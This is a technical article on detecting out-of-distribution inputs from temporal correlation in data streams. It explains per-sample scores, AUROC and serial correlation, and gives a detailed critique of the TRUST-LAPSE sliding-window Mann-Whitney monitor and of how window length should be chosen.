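# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from temporal correlation in a data stream

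## What a sequence of inputs shows that a single input does not

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs to a machine-learning model that do not resemble its training data. Inputs that do resemble the training data are called in-distribution, or normal. Most research considers inputs one at a time, so a detector accepts or flags each photograph without considering earlier ones. Deployed models often work on streams instead, such as video from a car's camera, an hours-long electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity), or a series of requests from one user. Neighbouring inputs in such a stream are correlated, and a detector can use that correlation.

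When a car drives from clear air into a fog bank, the first hazy frames look almost like the clear ones before them. A minute later the camera shows nothing beyond a hundred metres, but the driving software keeps planning paths. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) measured how fog affects Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that plans a path and writes a short explanation of it, by adding synthetic fog to the camera images of 1,996 recorded drives. Dense fog, with visibility of about 100 metres, changed the explanation in 33.8% of the drives and moved the planned path by more than 5 metres in 47.3%. That distance is a norm over all 64 points of the path, so 5 metres is equivalent to roughly 0.6 metres at a typical point. The average error against the path actually driven rose only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres, and faint sensor noise alone changed 18.1% of the explanations,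 so part of the effect is sensitivity to any disturbance. Priyadershi and Frtunikj worry about silent failures, in which the model loses the car ahead in the fog, writes that the road is clear, and keeps its lane.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

The mechanism is easiest to see in a classifier. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

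$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead for one class gives it a probability near 1. With two classes, a lead of 4 gives 98%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

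The probabilities also compare only the model's own classes, so a classifier of cats and dogs must divide 100% between cat and dog, even for a picture of something else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a model can confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane happens to share the features that separate the two. Training gave the model no reason to learn what an airplane looks like.

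*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Under a mild condition on the weights, the network's confidence in some class tends to 100% as almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor. Once the factor is large enough, the network is a single linear function plus a constant, so the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the factor. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so the argument about the airplane matters more for a camera.

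### From an input to a score

Detectors therefore need a better measure of unfamiliarity than the predicted class, and many compute one from the network's internal values. *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) describes a classifier as two functions applied in succession. An encoder $h$ maps the input $x$ to a vector $h(x)$, called the input's embedding, and the second function maps the embedding to a label. The embedding usually comes from the layer just before the logits and may have around a thousand coordinates.

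A per-sample score $s(x)$ is a number computed from one input alone that measures how unlike the training data the input is. Here a higher score always means less like the training data; many papers flip the sign. The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

A confidence score that reaches 91% for noise can still be used to detect noise, because detection only requires ranking inputs, and confidence on real digits tends to be higher still. In the same experiment, the score separated digits from noise fairly well.

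The Mahalanobis score uses the embedding. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of the training inputs in each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how embeddings scatter around their class means. The score is the (squared) distance to the nearest class mean:

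$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training embeddings vary less.

This construction assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same scatter in every class. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the assumption fails badly for some strong image models because the lengths of their embeddings vary far more than the assumption allows. One such model missed 58.2% of the OOD images in a standard test, while a slightly less accurate classifier whose embeddings fitted the assumption missed 31.3%. Rescaling every embedding to length one before computing the distance consistently improved detection across 44 models.

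### What a threshold on single inputs can achieve

To turn a score into a decision, a detector flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. A common way to judge the score before choosing a threshold is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of normal inputs flagged by mistake, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading, which Hendrycks and Gimpel give: it is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one,

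$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{OOD}}) > s(X_{\text{normal}})\big),$$

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose that normal inputs have scores in a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that OOD inputs have the same curve with its centre at 1. The AUROC is then 0.76, about what Bhaskhar and colleagues obtained for single EEG clips (0.771) and a little above their result for spoken words (0.739). The two curves overlap over most of their width. An input with a score of 0.7 could easily be either, and no threshold can change that. Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other:

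| False alarms among normal inputs | Misses among OOD inputs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 31% | 31% |
| 74% | 5% |

Researchers usually report a detector's performance at a 5% false alarm rate. For a camera recording 30 frames per second, that is 90 false alarms a minute in clear weather. The AUROC also does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. If one frame in a thousand is OOD, this detector raises about 190 false alarms for each true one.

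Li and colleagues tested 14 image models and found that scores based on the logits or the softmax missed over 60% of OOD images on average, at the setting with 5% false alarms. To test how much of the overlap between normal and OOD images lies in the embeddings themselves, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings labeled as normal or OOD, which no real detector would have. It still could not fully separate the two groups on hard datasets, even with the largest network they tried. A more flexible classifier might have done better, so this does not prove that the information is missing from the embeddings, but it suggests that better scoring formulas alone will not remove the overlap.

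Results for fog are more mixed. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on street scenes with synthetic fog. Even in the denser fog, three scores from the outputs of a driving network (energy, maximum logit and entropy, all relatives of the softmax score) were close to guessing, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.64. But a score that used the same network's gradients reached 0.98, and a separate, broadly trained image model combined with a density estimate missed no dense-fog images at the 5% setting. In light fog, that combination was the best detector compared, but it missed 36% of the images. So a good enough score can detect dense fog without a sequence, but a sequence matters in the haze that comes before it, when single frames are ambiguous and hundreds of them are available.

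### Three meanings of "temporal correlation"

Researchers use "temporal correlation" to mean different properties of a stream. One helps a detector, another hinders it, and a third is itself something to monitor.

**OOD inputs arrive in runs**, meaning several in a row. Fog that covers one frame will cover the next few hundred, and an EEG from a patient unlike those in the training data stays unfamiliar for the whole recording. A detector can therefore combine evidence from consecutive inputs. In the bell-curve example, it could average 25 consecutive scores instead of judging each one. If the scores are independent, the spread of the average falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. A threshold halfway between the two centres then gives 0.6% false alarms and 0.6% misses, compared with 31% of each for the single-input detector at its halfway point. Bhaskhar and colleagues rely on runs when they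 compare a sliding window of recent scores (25 for images) with a reference window of normal ones.

Pooling can make even a very poor score useful, but it takes many more inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs; the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. By the same bell-curve calculation, reducing both error rates to 1% takes about 1,260 independent inputs, compared with 22 for a score with an AUROC of 0.76. Pooling also depends on OOD inputs arriving in a run. A lone OOD input among 24 normal ones shifts the window's average by only 0.04, which is too little to detect against a spread of 0.2.

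**Neighbouring normal inputs resemble each other.** Consecutive frames from a surveillance camera often show the same object with minor variations. *ADVMEM* (2025) describes this redundancy in work on test-time adaptation, which updates a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Twenty-five frames of one parked van are therefore not independent samples. If the van scores high, all of the frames do, and the window looks like a shift even though nothing has changed.

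Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, treat this resemblance separately from a change in the data's distribution, and put a figure on what it costs. In their analysis, a batch of $B$ correlated inputs is worth an independent batch of size

$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{C}, \qquad C = 1 + \frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}},$$

where $\varrho$, between 0 and 1, bounds how slowly the dependence between inputs fades with the distance between them. With $\varrho = 0.25$ the factor $C$ is 5, and 25 frames count as 5. They derived the formula for the updates of an adapting model, from an upper bound on the variance, so it errs towards pessimism. If the same reduction held for scores, though, the errors in the example would rise from 0.6% to 13%.

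**The order of inputs has a normal pattern.** A transition shift is a change in how inputs follow one another while each input still looks normal by itself. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of walking. The time a person takes for one stride reveals little, but the way stride times vary from step to step differs between healthy people and patients with Parkinson's disease. Its other examples include a skidding car, since no single frame shows the skid, and a camera that freezes and repeats one ordinary image. Kaur and colleagues class a window of inputs as this kind of OOD data if it would pass for normal once the order of its inputs was removed, for example by random shuffling. By this test, they class fog as a shift that single frames reveal.

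Averaging per-sample scores cannot detect a transition shift, however long the window, because the average does not depend on the order of the inputs. A detector has to compare inputs with their neighbours, which requires a stream whose normal order is regular enough to learn. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which uses order to improve a model's predictions, illustrates the risk of relying on order when a stream has little temporal structure. The method brought gains on streams from wildlife cameras, wearable sensors and social media, but accuracy can suffer on streams whose inputs are nearly independent. To prevent this, the method includes an optional check that falls back towards the ordinary prediction when the data do not support a temporal pattern.

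A single stream can have all of these properties, and video of a road usually does, but detection methods differ in which one they need. A window test needs out-of-distribution inputs to arrive in runs, and its false-alarm rate depends on how strongly neighbouring normal inputs resemble each other. A detector of transition shifts needs normal inputs to follow a regular order, but it can work even when no single input is unusual. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes a related distinction between detecting change in a time series and detecting it in a stream of independent examples, which it treats as separate research topics that require very different approaches.

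### Measuring serial correlation

The resemblance between neighbours has a standard measure. Serial correlation is the tendency of an input, or its score, to resemble the ones just before it. Statisticians also call it autocorrelation, which StatLect's *Autocorrelation* defines as the linear correlation between two terms of the same sequence. The lag-1 correlation coefficient applies this to immediate neighbours. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with mean $\bar{s}$,

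$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(s_t-\bar{s})(s_{t+1}-\bar{s})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_t-\bar{s})^2}.$$

Of the several variants, this one is the most common in time-series analysis, and NIST's *Certification Method and Definitions* also uses it. A value near 0 means that consecutive scores have almost no linear relationship. A value near 1 means that scores drift slowly, and a negative value means that high and low scores tend to alternate.

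Reordering the same five scores can change their lag-1 autocorrelation $r_1$ without changing their mean or spread. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the mean is 3, the products of neighbouring deviations add up to 4, the squared deviations add up to 10, and $r_1 = 4/10 = 0.4$. In the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, $r_1 = -0.7$. A threshold on single scores would make the same decision about each score in both orders.

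The coefficient covers only immediate neighbours, so a pattern that repeats every tenth input can leave it near zero. It also rises when the average score changes partway through the recording, even if the scores are independent before and after the change. A recording that runs from clear air into fog will therefore show serial correlation that comes partly from the fog. Estimating how much normal neighbours resemble each other therefore requires data already known to be normal.

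## Comparing a sliding window of scores with a reference window

TRUST-LAPSE, the method behind the EEG and spoken-word results quoted above, pools evidence from a run of inputs. It assesses a classifier's prediction by comparing the scores of neighbouring inputs with scores from training data. The idea goes back to a conference poster on seizure detection, *Knowing When You Don’t Know* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2020), which combined a Mahalanobis score with a sliding window. They named the method TIME-LAPSE in a paper submitted in 2021. *TRUST-LAPSE* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) introduced the present name and reported tests on images, speech and EEGs.

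The method leaves the classifier unchanged. For each input, it computes a score and then a second number from a window of these scores. The system accepts the prediction if the second number is low, and abstains or alerts a person if it is high.

### Scoring one input against a coreset

The method first records where normal embeddings lie. Bhaskhar and colleagues pass a random fraction of the training inputs from every class through the encoder $h$ and store the resulting embeddings, which they call a coreset. The coreset can be small, since going from 2% of the training data to all of it raised the AUROC by 0.001 on spoken words, 0.002 on handwritten digits and 0.008 on small photographs. The EEG experiments used 2% throughout. A smaller coreset makes scoring faster, because one part of the score compares each new input with every stored embedding.

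A random draw can miss rare kinds of normal input. If a class has 5,000 training images and five show night scenes, a 2% coreset will miss all five about 90% of the time. In *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues choose stored examples more carefully. Their detector of unfamiliar driving scenes also uses a sliding window. They start from a set dense enough that every training input lies within a fixed distance of a stored example, then swap members to make the set more central.

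One of the two factors in TRUST-LAPSE's score, $s_{\text{dist}}$, is the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, except that each class has its own covariance matrix instead of sharing one with all the others. In the spoken-word test, this change alone raised the AUROC from 0.658 to 0.728, and the gains on images were smaller. Separate matrices also require more data per class, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer embeddings than there are coordinates has no inverse. With 100 stored embeddings per class and 512 coordinates each, the score would require a pseudo-inverse or some regularisation.

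The other factor is a cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Bhaskhar and colleagues take the largest similarity between the new input and any member of the coreset, and multiply:

$$s_{\text{sim}}(x) = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{coreset}} \frac{h(x)\cdot h(x_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert \,\lVert h(x_i)\rVert}, \qquad s_{\text{LSS}}(x) = s_{\text{dist}}(x)\cdot s_{\text{sim}}(x)$$

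An unfamiliar input should have a large distance and a small similarity, so in the formula as printed, one factor raises the product while the other lowers it. Suppose a normal input has distance 10 and similarity 0.95, and an OOD input has distance 20 and similarity 0.45. The products are 9.5 and 9.0, so the OOD input gets the lower mistrust score. With $1 - s_{\text{sim}}$ in place of $s_{\text{sim}}$, the products would be 0.5 and 11, which fits the stated intention that the product act as a logical AND.

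In the experiments, both factors probably changed in the same direction as inputs became less normal. On spoken words, the distance alone reached an AUROC of 0.728, the similarity alone 0.658 and their product 0.739. If the factors had changed in opposite directions, multiplying them would more likely have lowered the result. Bhaskhar and colleagues also normalise the factors when only one has a fixed range, and this step could include a change of sign, though they mention none. The code would settle the question, but in April 2023 Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2023) announced in the project's repository, *TrustLapse*, that they were still cleaning it up. Anyone who rebuilds the method should check on held-out data that normal inputs score lower than out-of-distribution ones.

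### Reducing each embedding to one number

Bhaskhar and colleagues compare windows of scores, although reducing perhaps a thousand coordinates to one score seems to discard information that could help distinguish two sets of inputs. They considered comparing windows of raw embeddings but rejected the idea without an experiment, arguing that such tests scale poorly to many dimensions. Their chosen test also relies on ranking, and vectors have no natural ranking.

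For the scaling argument, they cite *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014), which studies tests that compare two samples through the similarities or distances between pairs of points. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Reddi and colleagues held the difference fixed, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, by moving only the first coordinate of the mean. Power fell as the dimension grew, at every test setting they tried. Earlier simulations had suggested that these tests keep their power in high dimensions, but some of them had made the difference larger as they added coordinates. Moving the mean from $(0, 0, \dots, 0)$ to $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, for example, adds a difference in every new coordinate.

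If each window holds 50 embeddings whose coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, shifting the mean of one coordinate by 1 adds 1 on average to the squared distance between the two window means. Without a shift, that squared distance has a standard deviation of 0.06 for a single coordinate and 1.8 for 1,000 coordinates, so a shift that is easy to detect in one dimension is hard to distinguish from chance variation in 1,000.

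A scalar score does not necessarily do better. The Mahalanobis distance also adds up all the coordinates, and in the same example the shift raises the average score by 1, while chance variation between windows is about 9. The raw embeddings would therefore be better for detecting a small, consistent shift in one direction. The score works better when OOD inputs scatter in many directions, far from every class, because their average embedding may hardly move while each input's distance rises. TRUST-LAPSE assumes that OOD inputs behave this way.

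### Filling the two windows

The reference window $R$ holds $w_A$ scores of randomly chosen training inputs. The sliding window $S_t$ holds $w_B$ consecutive scores from the stream and moves forward one input at a time. Bhaskhar and colleagues made both windows 25 scores long for images and 50 for audio and EEGs, after finding similar results for lengths of 15 to 30 and 40 to 60, respectively.

TRUST-LAPSE takes its two-window design from Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke's *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (2004), but changes what the reference window contains. Kifer and colleagues fill it with the first points after the last detected change. When a car enters fog, their method would report a change, use the fog as its new baseline and stop reporting changes. TRUST-LAPSE keeps comparing the stream with the training data, so it can go on flagging inputs until the fog lifts. That suits a monitor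 meant to show whether the model's predictions can be trusted.

The method allows reference scores to be drawn from the coreset, but this biases the comparison. Every coreset member has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, and on average it lies closer to its class mean than a new input does, because that mean was computed partly from it. Scores for unseen normal inputs will therefore differ from the reference even when the input distribution has not changed. Reference scores from normal data used in neither training nor the coreset avoid this bias. When a monitor flags inputs that the model handles well, Bhaskhar and colleagues advise adding representative examples to the coreset or updating the reference window. They also suggest comparing the results from several reference windows.

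The printed definition of the window runs from $s(x_t)$ to $s(x_{t+w_B})$, so the verdict on an input depends on later inputs. With 60-second EEG clips and a window of 50, the verdict on a clip would come 50 minutes later. Elsewhere, the first version of the paper describes the window as covering the last few samples, as Kifer and colleagues define theirs. A live system has to use this backward-looking window. It produces the same values but assigns them to the newest input in the window, so the flags start and end later.

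### The Mann-Whitney test

To compare the windows, TRUST-LAPSE uses the Mann-Whitney test, which counts how often a score from the sliding window exceeds one from the reference window:

$$U = \#\{(i,j) : S_j > R_i\},$$

with ties counting half. Suppose the reference scores are 1, 2 and 4 and the sliding scores are 3, 5 and 6. The 3 exceeds two reference scores, and the 5 and the 6 exceed all three, so $U = 8$ out of 9 pairs. If the scores are independent and both windows come from the same distribution, all 20 ways of dividing the six ranks between the windows are equally likely. Four of them give a result at least this lopsided in one direction or the other, so the two-sided p-value is 20%. Three scores per window are too few to conclude anything.

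The test uses only ranks, so the distribution of $U$ under this null hypothesis does not depend on the shape of the scores' distribution, provided that ties are rare. That is useful for a product of a distance and a similarity, whose distribution nobody knows in advance. For larger windows, $U$ follows a bell curve approximately, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{w_A w_B}{2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{w_A w_B\,(w_A + w_B + 1)}{12}}.$$

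Two windows of 50 scores each form 2,500 pairs, so under the null hypothesis $U$ has a mean of 1,250 and a standard deviation of about 145. Bhaskhar and colleagues chose a two-sided test at the 5% level, which rejects the null hypothesis when $U$ is below about 966 or above about 1,534.

The AUROC is the chance that an OOD input outscores a normal one, so the expected $U$ for a window full of OOD inputs is the AUROC times the number of pairs. The following figures are a calculation from the AUROCs that Bhaskhar and colleagues measured on single inputs, and they assume that the reference window represents normal inputs fairly:

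| Task | Scores per window | AUROC for single inputs | Mean of $U$ without a shift | Expected $U$, OOD window | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | 50 | 0.739 | 1,250 | 1,848 | 4.1 |
| EEGs | 50 | 0.771 | 1,250 | 1,928 | 4.7 |
| Images | 25 | 0.814 | 312.5 | 509 | 3.8 |

If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the test would detect about 99% of the windows filled with OOD words or images, at a 5% false-alarm rate per window. A threshold on single spoken words with the same false-alarm rate would detect only about a quarter of the OOD words.

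Ranking also has a drawback. Kifer and colleagues point out that the Wilcoxon test, which is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney test, detects only certain kinds of change, such as a shift in the mean. If half of the scores in a window fell below every reference score and the other half rose above them, $U$ would be exactly 1,250 and the test would miss the change. Kifer and colleagues developed alternatives that search for the range of values whose share has changed most. This limitation is tolerable for a mistrust score, because the scores of OOD inputs should mostly rise.

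The choice of a two-sided test is more questionable. It also rejects when scores are unusually low, so a long stretch of especially typical inputs can trigger it. A one-sided test would ignore that stretch and, at the same false-alarm rate, detect more of the real shifts. The two-sided test does give some protection when a score ranks inputs the wrong way round. On the EEGs, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.358, meaning the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar recordings, and a two-sided test would treat this the same way as an AUROC of 0.642.

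### What the test takes from the order of inputs

The TRUST-LAPSE procedure computes no correlation coefficient between scores at any lag. $U$ depends only on which scores are in the window, not on their order. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 give the same $U$ against any reference window, although their lag-1 correlations are 0.4 and −0.7. In its abstract, however, TRUST-LAPSE describes the sequential score as determining "deviations in correlations over the sequence of past input representations". In the slides *TRUST-LAPSE*, Bhaskhar (2022) likewise describes estimating correlations over sequences of scores.

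Shuffling the scores within each window would therefore not change any result. The method relies only on OOD inputs arriving in runs, which is enough to detect fog or a new patient, but a transition shift does not change $U$.

Serial correlation among normal inputs causes errors in this method. Kifer and colleagues state that their points must be generated "sequentially and independently". Bhaskhar and colleagues describe the same approach but mention only that some distribution generates the points sequentially, not that the points are independent. According to the 2020 poster, the method even "Makes NO assumptions on data". The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the standard deviation of 145 holds only for independent scores. Correlated scores make the p-values too small.

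### Results on single inputs

The AUROCs in the table come from experiments that Bhaskhar and colleagues published in 2022. For speech, they trained a network on the spoken digits zero to nine and used 25 other words, such as "yes" and "bird", as OOD inputs. They trained the EEG network on recordings from patients aged 20 to 60 at Stanford. The OOD recordings came from a children's hospital and from Temple University Hospital, which has different equipment and patients. They trained the image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and used images of house numbers as OOD inputs.

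The score outperformed six alternatives on all three tasks, though by less than stated in the abstract. The AUROC for images is 84.1% in the abstract but 81.4% in the results table and the text. The abstract also lists improvements of more than 10 points, but the gains over the best alternative for each task were 5.9 points for speech, 12.4 for EEGs and 3.9 for images, according to the revised paper's results section. A threshold that caught 80% of the OOD inputs also flagged 44% of the normal spoken digits, 34% of the normal EEG clips and 31% of the normal images.

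Another speech experiment used digits from a second collection of recordings, which the network recognised well and which a monitor should therefore accept. When Bhaskhar and colleagues counted these digits as normal, TRUST-LAPSE had an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.644 for test-time dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much its predictions vary. When they counted the same digits as OOD, dropout rose to 0.821 and TRUST-LAPSE fell to 0.506. Dropout was responding largely to the recordings, while TRUST-LAPSE responded to the words. Bhaskhar and colleagues call dropout's behaviour a critical failure, which is reasonable if the goal is to decide whether to trust a prediction. A hospital that wants to know when its recording equipment has changed might prefer dropout.

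The quality of the embeddings limits how well the score works. With a simpler speech network, which classified 75% of the test digits correctly compared with 85% for the main one, the scores of digits and other words overlapped too much for the method to flag the other words. Bhaskhar and colleagues then trained the simpler network on the smaller, second collection of digits. It reached 97% accuracy on test digits from that collection but only 42% on digits from the first. The scores did separate the two collections, so a user could have detected the difference without labels for the new recordings. The method's success therefore depended on what the network had learned to distinguish, which is hard to judge from high accuracy on familiar data.

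### The simulated streams

To test the windows, Bhaskhar and colleagues simulated 1,000 streams of 10,000 inputs for each domain. They divided each stream into blocks of $k$ inputs, with $k$ between 50 and 5,000. They made each block OOD with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7 and normal otherwise, and filled it with random draws from the matching test data. They computed the Mann-Whitney statistic along the stream and split its values into two groups with 2-means clustering, which places each value in the group with the nearer average. They trusted the predictions in one group and flagged those in the other.

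Most streams had few errors:

| Domain | Streams with under 10% error | Streams with under 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| EEGs | over 73% | over 93% |
| Spoken words | over 85% | over 97% |

For images, accuracy was near 99% in more than 95% of the streams. These results support pooling and agree with the calculation above, which showed that even a mediocre score separates a window well once it is full of OOD inputs. However, a 20% error rate is a lenient standard, because a monitor that never flags anything also errs on 20% of the inputs on average when one block in five is OOD.

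The simulated streams resemble real ones only in having runs. The simulation draws clips at random within each block, so the test scores are as independent as the Mann-Whitney test requires. In a hospital, 50 consecutive clips may come from one patient with unusual but harmless brain activity. The simulation mixes clips from many patients, so one such patient cannot fill a window. The error rates therefore don't measure false alarms from correlated normal inputs, although Bhaskhar and colleagues motivate their method with streams of correlated inputs, namely the frames from a car's camera and hours of EEG.

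Every OOD run lasted at least 50 inputs, which is twice the window length for images and equal to it for speech and EEGs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the method handles brief runs, when normal scores dilute the OOD scores in the window.

Bhaskhar and colleagues also did not count a late response as an error if the detector noticed the change within one window length. Some allowance is fair, since no detector can react before it has evidence, but this one can cover much of the stream. With blocks of 50, windows of 50 and equal chances of normal and OOD, half of the block boundaries are real changes, and up to half of all inputs fall within the allowance. With blocks of 5,000, the share is 0.5%. The published error rates pool all block lengths, so readers cannot tell how much the allowance affected them. The appendix shows one stretch of an EEG stream in which the method found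 the change within 15 clips, but a distribution of detection delays over all the streams would have been more informative.

The clustering step is the biggest difference between the experiment and a working monitor. It needs the statistics of the whole stream before it can label the first input. It also always produces two groups, so it would flag a large share of the inputs even if all of them were normal. The simulation could have produced such streams, because a stream with blocks of 5,000 inputs has only two blocks, and both could be normal. If Bhaskhar and colleagues had used all block lengths and probabilities equally often, about one stream in ten would have contained a single kind of input, and 2-means would have mislabelled roughly half of that stream. The results for speech and images are too good for that, so they must have used a different mixture of settings or a safeguard that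 the paper does not describe.

A live monitor needs a threshold fixed in advance. The 5% level of the Mann-Whitney test is unsuitable because a stream of 10,000 inputs involves nearly 10,000 overlapping tests, and about 500 of them would reject even if every input were normal and independent. Kifer and colleagues therefore set their threshold for the whole stream by simulating many streams without a change and recording the largest value of the statistic in each. TRUST-LAPSE adopted their windows but not this step.

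It is also unclear how much of the success on streams comes from the new score and how much from the window. Bhaskhar and colleagues plot their windowed score beside the competing scores and note that it separates normal from OOD stretches most clearly, but they did not window the competing scores. By the same calculation as before, the best competitor on images, with an AUROC of 0.775, would if windowed put an OOD window 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.8 for TRUST-LAPSE. The gap is wider on EEGs, at 2.5 compared with 4.7. Bhaskhar and colleagues note that the window works on any sequence of scores, and they leave its use with other scores to future work.

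## Choosing the window length, and what happens when OOD inputs do not arrive in runs

Real OOD runs can be shorter than the window, unlike the runs Bhaskhar and colleagues simulated. A car may cross a fog bank in a few seconds, or one unusual patient's EEG clips may reach the monitor interleaved with those of nine other patients. The window then contains both normal and OOD scores, which weakens the test.

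### How a mixed window dilutes the signal

Suppose that the reference window and the sliding window each hold $n$ scores, and that a share $q$ of the sliding window is OOD. A normal score exceeds a reference score half the time, and an OOD score does so with probability $A$, the AUROC for single inputs. The Mann-Whitney statistic $U$ therefore has the expected value

$$E[U] = n^2\left(\frac{1-q}{2} + qA\right) = \frac{n^2}{2} + n^2 q\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

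For windows of equal length and independent scores, the standard deviation of $U$ without a shift is $n\sqrt{(2n+1)/12}$. Dividing the excess over $n^2/2$ by it gives the strength of the signal:

$$z = q\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) n \sqrt{\frac{12}{2n+1}}$$

The expected signal is proportional to the share of the window that is OOD. For the spoken-word detector, with $n = 50$ and $A = 0.739$, it is 4.1 standard deviations when the whole window is OOD, 0.8 when a fifth of it is, and 0.08 when only one input is. The test rejects above 1.96, and the expected signal reaches that level when about 24 of the 50 inputs are OOD. Even then, a single test rejects only about half the time, because $U$ varies around its expected value. The window needs roughly 40 OOD inputs for the test to reject 90% of the time.

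A better score hardly helps the test detect isolated OOD inputs, because the test uses ranks, and an extreme score counts no more than one just above the normal range. Even if every OOD input scored higher than every normal one, so that $A = 1$, a single OOD input in the window would add only 0.17 standard deviations to the test statistic. A threshold on individual scores would catch the same input with certainty.

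In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured this dilution on images. They simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and missing classes, and compared a classifier's softmax outputs on shifted and normal images. With 50 images, their best method detected 61% of the shifts that affected all the data, 52% of those that affected half, and 24% of those that affected a tenth.

For large $n$, the formula above depends on $q\sqrt{n}$, so halving the OOD share should require four times as many inputs. Measurements from a different test agree fairly well. The method needed 200 images to detect 60% of the shifts when half of the data was affected, and 1,000 images to detect 54% when a tenth was affected. The formula would predict that 1,250 images with a tenth affected give the same detection rate as 50 images with half affected. The fit is looser for samples of 10 or 20. *Beyond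 Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced three of the study's other tests with a mean error of 0.03 to 0.05, which gives some reassurance about the original measurements.

### Matching the window to the run

When a run begins, OOD inputs enter the sliding window one at a time. After $k$ of them the share is $k/n$, and the expected signal reaches 1.96 when

$$k = \frac{1.96}{(A-\frac{1}{2})\sqrt{12/(2n+1)}} \approx \frac{0.8\sqrt{n}}{A - \frac{1}{2}}.$$

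The delay is 24 inputs for the spoken-word detector. It grows with the square root of the window length, so a detector with a window four times as long takes twice as long to respond. A longer window gives a stronger signal, but only if the run of OOD inputs lasts long enough to fill it. If the run ends first, the rest of the window holds normal scores, which add noise but no signal.

| Window length | OOD inputs until the expected signal reaches 1.96 | Peak signal, run of 30 | Peak signal, run of 200 |
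|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 19 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 24 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 34 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 48 | 1.2 | 8.3 |

For a run of 30 OOD inputs, the best window length is 30, and a window of 100 will probably miss the run. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) describes the same effect for a moving sum of scores. A run of length $l$ raises the expected sum over a window of length $L$ by at most the rise per input times the smaller of $l$ and $L$, so making the window longer than the run adds noise without increasing this maximum.

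If the run length is known, Noonan sets the window equal to it. If only lower and upper bounds are known, the detector can compute a statistic for every length between them and use the largest. Without bounds, this search takes too much computation to run in real time, but Noonan considers it unlikely that a user would know nothing about the length. Running a few windows in parallel, for example of 15, 50 and 200 scores, approximates the search with less computation. Each window then needs a stricter threshold, because using several creates more chances of a false alarm.

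The formula also explains why Bhaskhar and colleagues saw little difference between windows of 40 and 60 for speech. The expected signal from a full window is 3.7 at length 40 and 4.5 at length 60, and their runs were long enough for the signal to come close to these values. Their result doesn't show that a window of 60 would work for runs of 20.

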